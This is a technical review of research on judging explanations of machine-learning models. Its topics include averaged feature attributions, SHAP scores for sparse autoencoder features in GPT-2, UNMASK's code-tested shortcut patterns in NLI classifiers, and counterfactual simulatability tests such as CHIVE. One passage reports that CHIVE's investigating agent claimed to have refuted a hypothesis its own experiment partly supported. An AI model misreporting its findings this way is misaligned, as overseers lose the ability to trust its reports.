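For the two real models, the feature rankings differed between measures in similar ways. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value (0.43) but was among the top three for 34%. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked high by typical range, so the red count may matter mainly for a few unusual patients.

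Okeson and colleagues then showed the rankings to seven of the ten developers. Five discussed looking for disagreements to learn about the model or start debugging it. One noticed a group of patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausible. Several became less sure of what the model had learned. The most common complaint was the time it would take to compare four rankings.

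The study did not measure how changing a feature affected either model's output, so it cannot show which ranking was most faithful. It does show that the "most important feature" depends on how the scores are summarized.

### Grouping inputs before summarising them

If features matter on different inputs, one alternative is to sort the inputs into groups and summarise each group separately. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at this, called GAM, in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

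1. Compute local scores for each input with a method such as LIME.
2. Take absolute values and divide by their sum, so that the scores for each input add up to 1.
3. Measure the distance between every two inputs by how differently their scores rank the features, giving more weight to features with large scores.
4. Choose K inputs whose scores are most typical, assign every other input to the nearest of these, and report the K sets of scores with the size of each group.

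A test of GAM used simulated data with two features, A and B. In one group of inputs only A predicted the label, and in the other only B did. A small neural network trained on 10,000 inputs reached 99% accuracy, and GAM was then applied with LIME scores to 2,000 other inputs.

| | Group 1: share of A / share of B | Size | Group 2: share of A / share of B | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A predictive in 50% of inputs | 0.93 / 0.07 | 953 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 1,047 |
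| A predictive in 75% of inputs | 0.94 / 0.06 | 1,436 | 0.13 / 0.87 | 564 |

The expected group sizes were 1,000 and 1,000 in the first case and 1,500 and 500 in the second, so GAM came close. If every input had the typical scores of its group, averaging over all inputs in the first case would give about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B. A reader could conclude from these averages that the model uses both features about equally on each input, which is wrong for both groups.

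The check is easier than it looks, though, because GAM's distance between two inputs is 0 whenever their scores rank the features in the same order. Two features have only two possible orders, so finding two groups amounts to counting how often A scored higher than B. The result mostly reflects how good the LIME scores were. Ibrahim and colleagues also replaced LIME with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a reference input to the actual one. The balanced data then split into groups of 610 and 1,390. They had searched for a reference input that gave a neutral prediction, and report that results varied greatly with the reference input chosen. With a third method, DeepLIFT, both the scores and the groups varied greatly. They report the size of each group but not how many inputs were put in the right one.

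GAM does not separate opposite effects, because its second step discards the sign. Inputs on which "unpredictable" raises the output would be grouped with those on which it lowers the output, if the other scores were alike. A feature that matters in 2% of inputs gets its own group only if K is large enough. GAM also doesn't describe what the inputs in a group have in common, so someone still has to find a test b(x) that picks them out before there is a pattern to evaluate. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) takes a related approach, reducing many local explanations to a small set of simple models.

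### SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) checked averaged scores for sparse autoencoder features against the effect of switching those features off in a language model, which none of the comparisons above did. It used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer. The inputs were single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

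They trained two probes for SHAP to explain. These are small classifiers that predict the label from the features' activations at the last token. The linear probe reached an accuracy of 76%. The other, a neural network with one hidden layer, used 116 of the features and reached 74%. A feature's local score was its SHAP value for the probe's output on one sentence, and its global score was the signed mean of these values over 2,000 sentences.

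The ablation test used 100 sentences. For each one, Xie and Al-Moubayed took these steps:

1. Collect the 20 features with the largest local scores on that sentence and the 20 with the largest global scores, ignoring signs.
2. Set one of these features to zero at every token and run the rest of GPT-2.
3. Record the change in how strongly GPT-2 prefers "wonderful" to "awful" as the next word.
4. Repeat for each feature, then calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the recorded effects.

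A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The importance test compares the sizes of scores and effects, ignoring their signs. The direction test keeps the signs, so it also checks whether a feature pushes GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The table gives average correlations over the 100 sentences.

| | Importance: local | Importance: global | Direction: local | Direction: global |
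|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear probe, active features only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network, all candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural network, active features only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

When all candidate features were included, local scores ranked them by importance better than global scores did in every one of the 100 sentences, for both probes. But most of the globally high-ranking features are inactive in any given sentence. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so its effect is exactly 0. Local scores tend to be small for these features, while global scores don't depend on which features are active in the sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison using only the features active in each sentence.

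An invented sentence with four candidate features shows how much difference this can make.

| | Effect of ablation | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (active) | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Q (active) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| R (inactive) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| S (inactive) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Across all four features, the rank correlation with the effect is 0.74 for the local scores and −0.74 for the global scores. Yet only the global scores put P and Q in the right order. Among active features only, the correlation is −1 for the local scores and 1 for the global scores.

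The real results changed in the same way. With the linear probe, local scores no longer ranked importance better than global scores, and global scores' lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). With the neural network, global scores were clearly better, and local scores did better in only 27 of the 100 sentences. Local scores had been ahead mostly because they identified which features were active, which a researcher can read directly without SHAP. They did contain some other information, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed kept all the candidates and adjusted statistically for how active each one was, local scores still correlated with importance (0.184 for the linear probe and 0.150 for the neural network).

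Averaging seems to preserve information about which features consistently matter. Another test supports this. The researchers appended a short clause, such as "it was" plus a sentiment word, to neutral sentences and checked whether the scores ranked the features that changed above randomly chosen ones. Local and global scores both ranked the changed features higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers instead deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, both scores were close to chance, at 52% and 51%.

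### Why the averages lost the direction

Restricting the test to active features increased the advantage of local scores in predicting direction. They predicted it better in 88 of the 100 sentences with the linear probe and 92 with the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction that the local scores contain.

The local scores were still weak predictors of direction, with correlations of 0.144 and 0.094. Most of the gap comes from the global scores, which were worse than chance. The formula for the linear probe suggests why. SHAP measures each feature against its average activation in a set of background sentences, of which there were 100 here. The local score is

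φⱼ(x) = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j, xⱼ the feature's activation in the sentence and μⱼ its average activation in the background sentences. The signed mean over the 2,000 sentences is therefore wⱼ times the difference between two averages. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so this difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends largely on chance.

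Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.30 in the background sentences. In a sentence where its activation is 1.30, the local score is 2 × (1.30 − 0.30) = 2. If the feature's average activation over the 2,000 sentences is 0.28, the global score is 2 × (0.28 − 0.30) = −0.04, which has the opposite sign. A different background sample with an average of 0.26 would make the global score +0.04.

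The correlations were clearly negative, whereas chance alone would give correlations near zero. One possible reason is that about 87% of the activations are zero. A background sample of 100 sentences can greatly overestimate a feature's average if it happens to include a few strong activations, but it cannot underestimate a small average by much. The largest global scores would then tend to have the wrong sign. All 100 sentences share one set of global scores from one background sample, so the very small p-values for direction (below 10⁻¹⁴) are weak evidence of what another sample would give.

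A single number per feature can predict the direction of its effect much better than this. In a separate test on all 116 features, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature's activation at the last token and measured the same preference between the two words. The signed mean of the linear probe's SHAP values correlated at −0.054 with the direction of the effect. The probe's weight wⱼ, which is also the same for every sentence, correlated at 0.410. So the loss of direction comes from this particular average, not from describing many inputs with one number.

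Averaging the linear probe's SHAP values over only the sentences in which a feature is active would largely avoid the problem. The feature's activation there is normally above its overall average, so the result would have the same sign as the weight. If the example feature's activation averages 1.30 when it is active, its average score is 2 again. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test this average or the mean absolute value that most developers use.

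Even with a better average, the experiment would compare two different things, because the SHAP values explain the probe while the ablations measure GPT-2's preference between two words. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful", so low correlations do not prove that SHAP describes the probe badly. The scores also refer to the last token, whereas the ablations changed every token. The results cover one small model, one layer and one task. To support a claim about GPT-2 itself, researchers could average the measured ablation effects over the sentences in which a feature is active, which estimates the pattern effect without local scores.

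## Text patterns tested by editing them out

Researchers can estimate the effect of a text pattern by editing it out of many inputs. They need a definition of the pattern precise enough to check that each edit has removed it. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) has a language model make the edits and checks them with executable tests.

Their main experiments concern natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "The shop opens at nine every day" contradicts the hypothesis "The shop never opens before noon". The people who write such examples have habits that leave patterns in the data. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) note that one can accurately predict labels in these datasets from only one of the two sentences,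 which should be impossible. A classifier can learn these patterns instead of the task, which researchers call using a shortcut.

Earlier methods for finding shortcuts mostly looked for words. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, note that previous automatic methods listed single words and word pairs, or relied on maps of word importance. Wang, Sridhar and Yang (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, took words that strongly affected a model's decisions and compared them across datasets to separate genuine evidence from shortcuts. A line of code can express patterns that a list of words cannot, such as "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise".

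### Proposing patterns and checking the code

Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 training examples, balanced across labels, from a standard inference dataset called MNLI. They narrowed the candidate patterns as follows.

1. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. For each one it writes a description and a true-or-false test in Python. This gave 625 candidates.
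2. A program removes patterns with nearly identical descriptions, which left 395.
3. The program runs each test on the examples that GPT-4o was reading when it proposed the pattern. Qwen3-32B, a language model from another developer, compares the results with the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty tests. This left 301.
4. The program merges two patterns if they have similar wording and are true of largely the same examples, which left 172.
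5. Statistical tests select patterns associated with a label, and the ten with the highest scores go on to the editing stage.

Code detects whether a pattern is present more reliably than a language model does. In a separate check, Qwen3-32B's answers matched the code's results 94% of the time overall, but only 85% on tests that combined conditions.

Readers can also compare the code with its description. One pattern is described as "contradictory absolutes" in the premise and the hypothesis, but its code is true when exactly one of the two contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". The repair step missed this mismatch, so any result for the pattern applies to the code, not the description.

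The final ten include shortcuts that other researchers had already documented, such as word overlap between the sentences and negation in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as independent rediscovery, but their prompt to GPT-4o mentions word overlap and length ratios as things a test may measure, and GPT-4o may have learned about these shortcuts from published papers. A rerun with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produced a similar top ten, with eight matching patterns when using Qwen3-32B to compare the lists, but the same objections apply.

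### Testing for association with a label

The program counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. The published figures for negation words in the hypothesis imply roughly these counts per 3,000 examples.

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,720 |

The odds of contradiction are 316/280 = 1.13 with a negation word and 684/1,720 = 0.40 without one. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.84, which matches the reported 2.86 apart from rounding. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

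Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so a threshold of 0.05 would let through about 26 even if no pattern were associated with any label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a limit of k × 0.05/516, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. The limit is about 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and 0.0039 for the 40th.

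They run these tests on 70% of the examples and repeat them on the remaining 30%. A pattern has to be significant in both parts, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 each time. This guards against patterns that stood out by luck in the first part.

The held-out part contains few examples of rare patterns, though. The highest-ranked pattern, with an odds ratio of 10.01, has "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its published precision and coverage imply that it occurred in about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of which were contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the held-out examples to rank the patterns, which favours patterns whose odds ratios were high there by chance. A third set of examples would give a fairer estimate of the odds ratios.

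### Why the data cannot show what a model uses

Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and contradiction, and point out that this alone doesn't show whether BERT relies on the word. An odds ratio depends only on the texts and their correct labels, so it would be the same for a classifier that ignores negation. In the example about the shop, a classifier could answer "contradiction" by comparing the opening times, without relying on "never".

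The argument is right, but the example is confusing, because the figure of 2.86 in the paper's tables is for a list of 21 negation words, not for "never" alone. Its later tests also indicate that both classifiers studied do use that list.

Before editing anything, they look at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, such as sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If a classifier wrongly predicts contradiction more often for these than for examples without the pattern, the pattern passes. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers. Passing does not show that the pattern itself causes the errors, because pairs with negation words may differ from other pairs in ways that also mislead the classifier.

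### Editing the pattern out

GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program runs the pattern's test on the new text to check that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended label, and the program checks that the two labels match. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

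For each accepted edit, the program measures the shift in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern:

Δp = p(label | text after the edit) − p(label | text before the edit)

The published formula has the edited text in both terms, which would make every shift zero. This appears to be a misprint, since a pattern counts as used only if removing it lowers the probability. The average shift, which estimates the pattern effect with its sign reversed, must be below −3 percentage points, with p < 0.01.

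Removing all 21 negation words at once avoids the problem with "please" and "kindly", where one word can stand in for another, but it doesn't help with words missing from the list. In one published example, the hypothesis was that temples in Nepal could not take the pagoda form because "no one knows" this style. GPT-4o rewrote it so that temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The list includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed even though the hypothesis still contained a negation. GPT-4o's instructions forbid swapping in synonyms from outside the list, but the program cannot enforce this.

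### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

The editing test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. It confirmed the same patterns in all three trained copies of each model. The average shifts below appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were smaller than 3 points for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift (points) | Confirmed for |
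|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
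| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
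| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The best evidence that a model need not rely on a pattern in its training data comes from the pairs with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis and a word such as "is" in the premise. This pattern has an odds ratio of 5.39. The 78 edits to these pairs clearly affected BERT (p = 0.0025) but had almost no average effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

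Ravuru and Srivastava put more emphasis on the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01, which failed for both models. They take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a pattern with a strong association in the data. However, BERT's average shift was −7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed. The pattern failed because there were only 27 edited pairs, which gave a t-statistic of −1.64. With the same average and spread over 75 pairs, the t-statistic would be −1.64 × √(75/27) = −2.73, and the pattern would have passed. They acknowledge the low statistical power (0.34) and still consider the result consistent with BERT not using the pattern, but the data fit a moderate effect at least as well.

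The unconfirmed pattern, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, is also a special case of a confirmed one, the longer negation list that both models use. RoBERTa's effect for the full list is an average that includes pairs with "no" and "none" for which the effect was close to zero.

### What else the edits change

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. This problem is more serious because the examples they edit come from the training data and already have the label associated with the pattern, so a drop in that label's probability is a drop in the probability of the correct answer. If BERT gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, an edit that only makes the text less familiar can lower it by a lot but can raise it by at most 0.05. Harmless rewording could therefore produce a negative average shift.

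A paraphrase that leaves the pattern in place would measure the effect of rewording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and nearly as many, 14.1%, when they paraphrased one sentence instead. In another experiment, the number of changed answers rose with the share of words that a paraphrase altered, so they recommend a control that alters about as much text as the edit under test. They warn that a paraphrase may itself change the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict. Ravuru and Srivastava report no control of this kind.

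Another remedy is to compare two rewritten versions, as Reber and colleagues did with the misspelled film reviews. GPT-4o would remove the pattern and then put it back, so any unrequested change it makes both times cancels out. They also tested this on a small sentiment classifier, for which the length of a review should hardly matter. As they made long reviews in the sample more likely to be positive, comparing originals with single rewrites showed an increasingly negative effect of length. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. They prove that the method is unbiased if the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect simply adds to that of the pattern. Either condition may fail for negation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also used GPT-4o rewrites and re-rewrites to test reward models for biases such as length and vagueness.

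RoBERTa's results provide a partial control. If the edits to pairs with "no" or "none" had badly damaged the text, RoBERTa should have been affected too. But RoBERTa may be less sensitive to rewording in general, so this doesn't rule out the problem for BERT.

The edits may also change the correct label. Qwen3-32B, which checks the edits, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 examples from a dataset chosen because annotators disagreed on it, so its checks are far from perfect on hard cases. A graduate-level reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference. The reviewer counted five borderline cases as failures, such as a change from "never" to "rarely" that weakens a contradiction.

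Even a 10% failure rate could affect the results. If BERT's probability for contradiction correctly fell by 80 points in a tenth of the pairs and didn't change in the rest, the average shift would be −8 points, about the size of the reported shift for negation words. The borderline cases probably cause smaller drops, but even a 40-point drop in a tenth of the pairs would shift the average by 4 points, which exceeds the 3-point threshold. Researchers could check this by having people label all 421 edited pairs and repeating the test without the failures.

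### Removing one pattern or several

When an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, and the method attributes the whole shift to each pattern that disappears. Suppose a classifier of toxic comments reacts to insults but not to exclamations, and that removing an insult lowers the probability of "toxic" by 50 points. If half of the comments with exclamations also contain insults, removing both makes exclamations appear to have an average effect of 25 points. Ravuru and Srivastava describe their shifts as upper bounds on what each pattern contributes. This is reasonable if the other patterns push the classifier in the same direction, but removing a pattern that pushes the other way would cancel part of the shift.

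They ran a stricter test on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which GPT-4o had to remove one pattern and preserve the others. All ten patterns passed when GPT-4o removed them together, but interjections failed the stricter test for BERT (p = 0.068). *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) similarly accepts an edit only if the number of other concepts that change stays within a limit.

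Ravuru and Srivastava don't report any tests that remove a single pattern for natural language inference, where such tests would be most useful. Their edit to the example about Nepal removed four patterns at once, all associated with contradiction. The results support the claim that BERT relies on something in this group of overlapping patterns, but they don't show that it uses each confirmed pattern separately. Some pairs of patterns can't be tested separately. For example, an edit that removes all negation words from the hypothesis must also remove "no".

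### Praise and insults

The method also found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The patterns consisted of words such as "superb" and "stupid", and their average odds ratios were about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns had enough examples for the editing test, which did not show BERT using any of them. The average shifts were −0.26 points for SST-2 and −0.67 points for IMDB. The experiment used one trained copy of BERT per dataset.

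Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because words of praise express what the task measures and are not shortcuts. But the editing test is supposed to show whether a model uses a pattern, and a sentiment classifier could well use the word "superb". A likelier explanation is that GPT-4o has to keep a positive review positive, so the edited version still contains praise in some other form, which the classifier recognises. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions linked to these patterns from BERT's representations, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. Erasure is a much cruder intervention than editing, but the drop makes it unlikely that BERT had learned to ignore such words.

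Removing "idiot" and "stupid" from toxic comments produced the largest shift of any pattern in the study, −67 points for BERT. Insults are to toxicity roughly what praise is to a positive review, so by the same reasoning, removing them should have had little effect. The test therefore does not reliably separate shortcuts from genuine evidence. It measures how much a classifier's output changes when GPT-4o rewrites a text to say roughly the same thing without certain words. People still have to judge whether the classifier should respond to those words.

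In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) warn that making a classifier ignore a feature can be counterproductive if the feature really affects the correct label. They propose instead adjusting the classifier so its response to the feature matches the feature's estimated effect on the label.

### Retraining classifiers with the patterns

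If BERT relies on a shortcut, training it to rely less on that shortcut should improve its accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The HANS test set includes such examples for word overlap. BERT recognised over 97% of the true entailments in HANS but was right on fewer than 10% of the pairs that shared many words but were not entailments. Its overall accuracy was 52.4%.

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT together with a small model that was given only the patterns, so that BERT had less to gain from learning the patterns itself. They also gave more weight to rare combinations of patterns and labels. Accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

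A comparison with simpler patterns weakens this apparent evidence that the patterns were the right ones. The comparison used a version of the training without the extra weighting and replaced the ten patterns with the single words most strongly associated with each label. BERT reached 60.5% with these words, compared with 63.8% with UNMASK's patterns. The word list produced about 8 of the 11 points gained even though it cannot describe overlap between two sentences, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having identified overlap as the shortcut. The word list also had only one training run, and UNMASK's results varied widely between its three runs.

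They measured accuracy on CivilComments in the worst-performing of 16 groups, each combining one of two labels with one of eight identities that comments mention. They used the patterns to form balanced groups of training examples and retrained only BERT's last layer on those examples.

| Source of the groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% |
| Single words | 64.8% |
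| GPT-4o's patterns without statistical tests | 65.1% |
| Single words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| UNMASK, all ten patterns | 70.7% |
| UNMASK, nine patterns that passed the stricter editing test | 71.8% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% in 2023 with groups that people labelled by hand, and UNMASK did about as well without hand labels. The statistical tests helped, as did patterns more complex than single words. The editing test added only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. With the retraining method used for HANS, single words did better than UNMASK (69.3% against 66.0%). Accuracy after retraining depends heavily on the retraining method, so it is an unreliable measure of whether an explanation is faithful.

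### Larger models and reward models

All of the editing results come from the base sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, small classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. Ravuru and Srivastava picked these models because earlier work had identified shortcuts that each one uses, so they had something close to a known answer to compare against. They did not run the editing test on a model that writes free text.

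The researchers applied the search and the statistical tests to RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. In its safety section, refusals of requests for personal information were associated with the preferred answer (odds ratio 161). In another section, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones (odds ratio 6.39). In a third, the names of Harry Potter's school houses were associated with the preferred answer (odds ratio 3.6), and the researchers attribute this association to the topics of the questions. For one section, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

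They describe some of these findings as known biases of reward models, but they didn't run a reward model. The findings show which features are associated with the preferred answers in the benchmark, and a good reward model should learn some of these associations, such as the preference for refusing to reveal personal information.

Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that the association between length and reward was much larger than the effect of length they estimated by rewriting answers twice. They suggest that the supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of measuring association. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them with counterfactual tests, a step that UNMASK's study of preferences left out. This produced six potential biases.

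## Explanations tested by predicting behaviour on changed prompts

UNMASK tests patterns that can be written as code, on classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Many explanations of language models are less precise than code, and the behaviour they explain may be a paragraph of text. Another way to judge them is by whether they help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs they have not seen it answer. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

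In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations that models write in plain language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, but when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Its explanation was factually sound but misled readers about how it answers such questions.

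### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of related questions on which the model gives the answer that people infer from its explanation. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on tasks with two possible answers. Chen and colleagues call this low, but it is hard to interpret on its own. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of the related questions, someone who ignores the explanation and always guesses "yes" would also score 80%.

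Later studies therefore ask for two predictions. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the changed input. It then sees the same material again with the explanation added. The score is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The second term removes what the predictor could have worked out without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues ran only the condition with explanations.

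Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also calculate a normalised gain, which is the gain divided by the largest gain possible (100% minus the accuracy without the explanation). A rise from 80% to 90% is a normalised gain of 0.5, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a normalised gain of 0.2. They asked 18 models to classify cases from seven datasets, such as patients who may have heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five models, some of which were also among the 18, then predicted each model's answers on similar cases. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or a normalised gain of 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the model that wrote them.

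### How CHIVE investigates unexpected behaviour

Unlike real conversations, these datasets have a fixed list of features that could explain an answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and investigates its causes by editing prompts. Over 90% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The version that produces test data works as follows.

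1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags behaviour that is unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent running on Opus 4.6 proposes causes and tests them in roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a smaller model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
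4. Opus 4.6, acting as a separate judge, scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The pipeline keeps investigations with an average score of at least 8.

The fixed question makes free text easier to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation can seldom identify the exact text a model will write, but it can narrow the possibilities.

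In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B generated explanations of a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanations usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names had caused the error and tried these edits, among others.

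| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename both, to "a" and "b" | 3% |

The error usually occurs only when both names are present, whereas "please" and "kindly" in the earlier example each worked alone. Scoring the names one at a time would give 70 points to "max" and 80 to "min", although renaming both removes only about 83. The agent identified the pair as the cause because it could test a hypothesis about both names together.

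The agent's written report is less reliable than its measurements. For example, the agent reported that it had refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, even though asking Gemma for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they don't treat them as ground truth. Instead, they turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds excludes many doubtful labels. The false claims are plausible, since the agent considered them worth testing.

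For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues balanced true and false claims and filtered out vague mechanisms, results that did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once, leaving 1,294 claims.

### Three interpretability tools without a gain

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations.

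- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes in words the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at a chosen token, with a short description of each.

The tools could not change the activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The score is ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from two other companies.

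| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens, Opus's score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They also found no gain for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, or on Gemma's full set of 4,433 claims. Members of the team had helped develop the first two tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

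The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. A language model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

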